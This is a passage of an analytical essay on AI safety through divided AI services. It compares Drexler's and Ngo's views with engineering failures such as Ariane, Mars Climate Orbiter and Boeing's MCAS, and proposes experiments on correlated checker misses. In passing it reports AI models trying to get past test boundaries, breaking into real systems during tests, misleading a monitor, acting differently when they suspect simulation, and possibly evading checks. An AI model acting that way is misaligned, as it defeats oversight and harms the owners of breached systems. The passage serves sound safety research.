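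In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler lists conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude, such as having many systems, restricting communication between them and giving them different histories and objectives. Several of these would do little against a shared mistake. Ariane's two units did not need to communicate to fail together, and more units of the same kind would not have helped. Differences in systems' training and in what they are told seem more useful, because they can disrupt both collusion and shared mistakes.

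The evidence is mixed on whether using a different model matters more than providing different information. Models from one company can behave very differently, as Anthropic found when it compared how often its models tried to get past a test boundary. Changing the information alone can also make a large difference. Anthropic's monitor flagged far more of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident when it wasn't given the model's reasoning. Yet models from different companies all broke into real systems during tests with Irregular. None of these cases was designed to separate the effect of a shared model from that of shared information.

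An experiment could separate them. If two checkers each miss a proportion p of faults, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

proportion missed by both = p² + r × p × (1 − p)

If p is 10%, the pair misses 1% of faults when r is 0, 5.5% when r is 0.5 and 10% when r is 1. Researchers could plant faults in finished work and measure r for checkers with the same or different models, and with the same or different information. If different information were enough to bring r close to zero, one model could safely fill several roles. If r stayed high, companies would need checkers from different developers, or ordinary programs that don't use a model. A unified agent that reviews its own work uses the same model and information for the work and the review, so its r is probably high.

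### Whether the integrator becomes a broad agent

Ngo thought that combining services to perform new tasks would take a broad understanding of the world. The service in charge would also have to plan and supervise work over long periods. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them, and a unified agent would still control the divided system.

The engineering record supports part of this argument, since a good integrator needs authority over the parts and knowledge of how they work. Anthropic also used a stronger model for the lead agent in its research system than for the subagents. But putting an agent in charge doesn't guarantee good results. In one experiment, Anthropic had groups of agents with a shared forum and code repository build computer games for 12 hours. It told some groups which roles to fill and gave others a chief executive. Neither change made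 much difference, and the games were bad in every version of the experiment.

Drexler would divide the integrator's job too, separating the systems that propose plans from those that evaluate them, carry them out and monitor the results. People would choose between the plans. HealthCare.gov is a partial precedent, because QSSI kept the contractors informed while government officials kept authority over the project. In shared aircraft computers, part of the integrator's work is a bounded calculation of whether all the functions fit. Everitt and colleagues also thought the services model did not naturally fit the view of a whole system as an agent, although one could model each service as an agent.

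In the discussion under Shah's summary, Wei Dai asked why a planning service with a bounded task, such as producing a plan to cure cancer, couldn't produce a catastrophic plan. People could reject the plan if they read it, but someone in a hurry might connect the planner directly to machines that carry out its plans. Shah replied that the danger would then come from the plan, not the planner's goals. He thought this would be easier to deal with, though he couldn't fully explain why. His answer is reasonable if someone examines the plan, but it is little reassurance if machines carry the plan out before anyone reads it. Drexler also wrote that there is no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

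The disagreement is about how much performance an integrator would lose if it were restricted. Researchers could test this by comparing two versions of the same model on projects of increasing length. One version would keep its memory between tasks and act on its own plans. The other would start each task afresh, with a fixed budget and separate approval for each plan. If the restricted version kept up even on projects lasting months, Drexler's design would be competitive. If it fell further behind as the projects got longer, companies would be under pressure to remove the restrictions, as Ngo expected.

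### Where the comparison with engineering breaks down

AI services can share information far more easily than engineering teams can. The navigators who joined Mars Climate Orbiter late could not have absorbed the whole history of its design in an afternoon, but an AI service can read another's complete working record in minutes. This removes one of the main reasons for relying on short interface documents. However, ten agents that each read a record of 100,000 tokens use a million tokens before they do any work. A shared record can also spread a false belief, as it did to Anthropic's monitor, and companies that compete with each other won't want to share everything.

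Developers can also test an AI service millions of times, which nobody can do with a rocket. A million independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in a million. As with the Ariane sensor unit, the result would apply only to the conditions tested. Anthropic's models may also have acted differently when they concluded that they were in a simulation, a problem that Ariane's engineers didn't face with a sensor.

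Nobody can state precisely the conditions under which a trained model works reliably, so interface documents and formal contracts protect a system of AI services less than they protect a spacecraft. The exception is when they cover actions that an ordinary program can block.

An AI service might also pursue aims of its own, and engineers don't normally design for components that try to evade checks. Drexler argues that developers train models to perform tasks, not to preserve themselves, and that a system with a bounded task has little reason to seek power. Ngo doubted that this would hold for a service that manages other services over long periods. If he is right, a test that reliably finds accidental faults could miss deliberate ones.

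The closest precedents in the engineering record are the companies, which had interests of their own. Boeing employees, for example, agreed not to call MCAS new when talking to people outside the company. A more detailed interface document would not have solved that problem if Boeing had written it. The FAA needed its own way to check what Boeing told it, and a company that relies on AI services would need the same.
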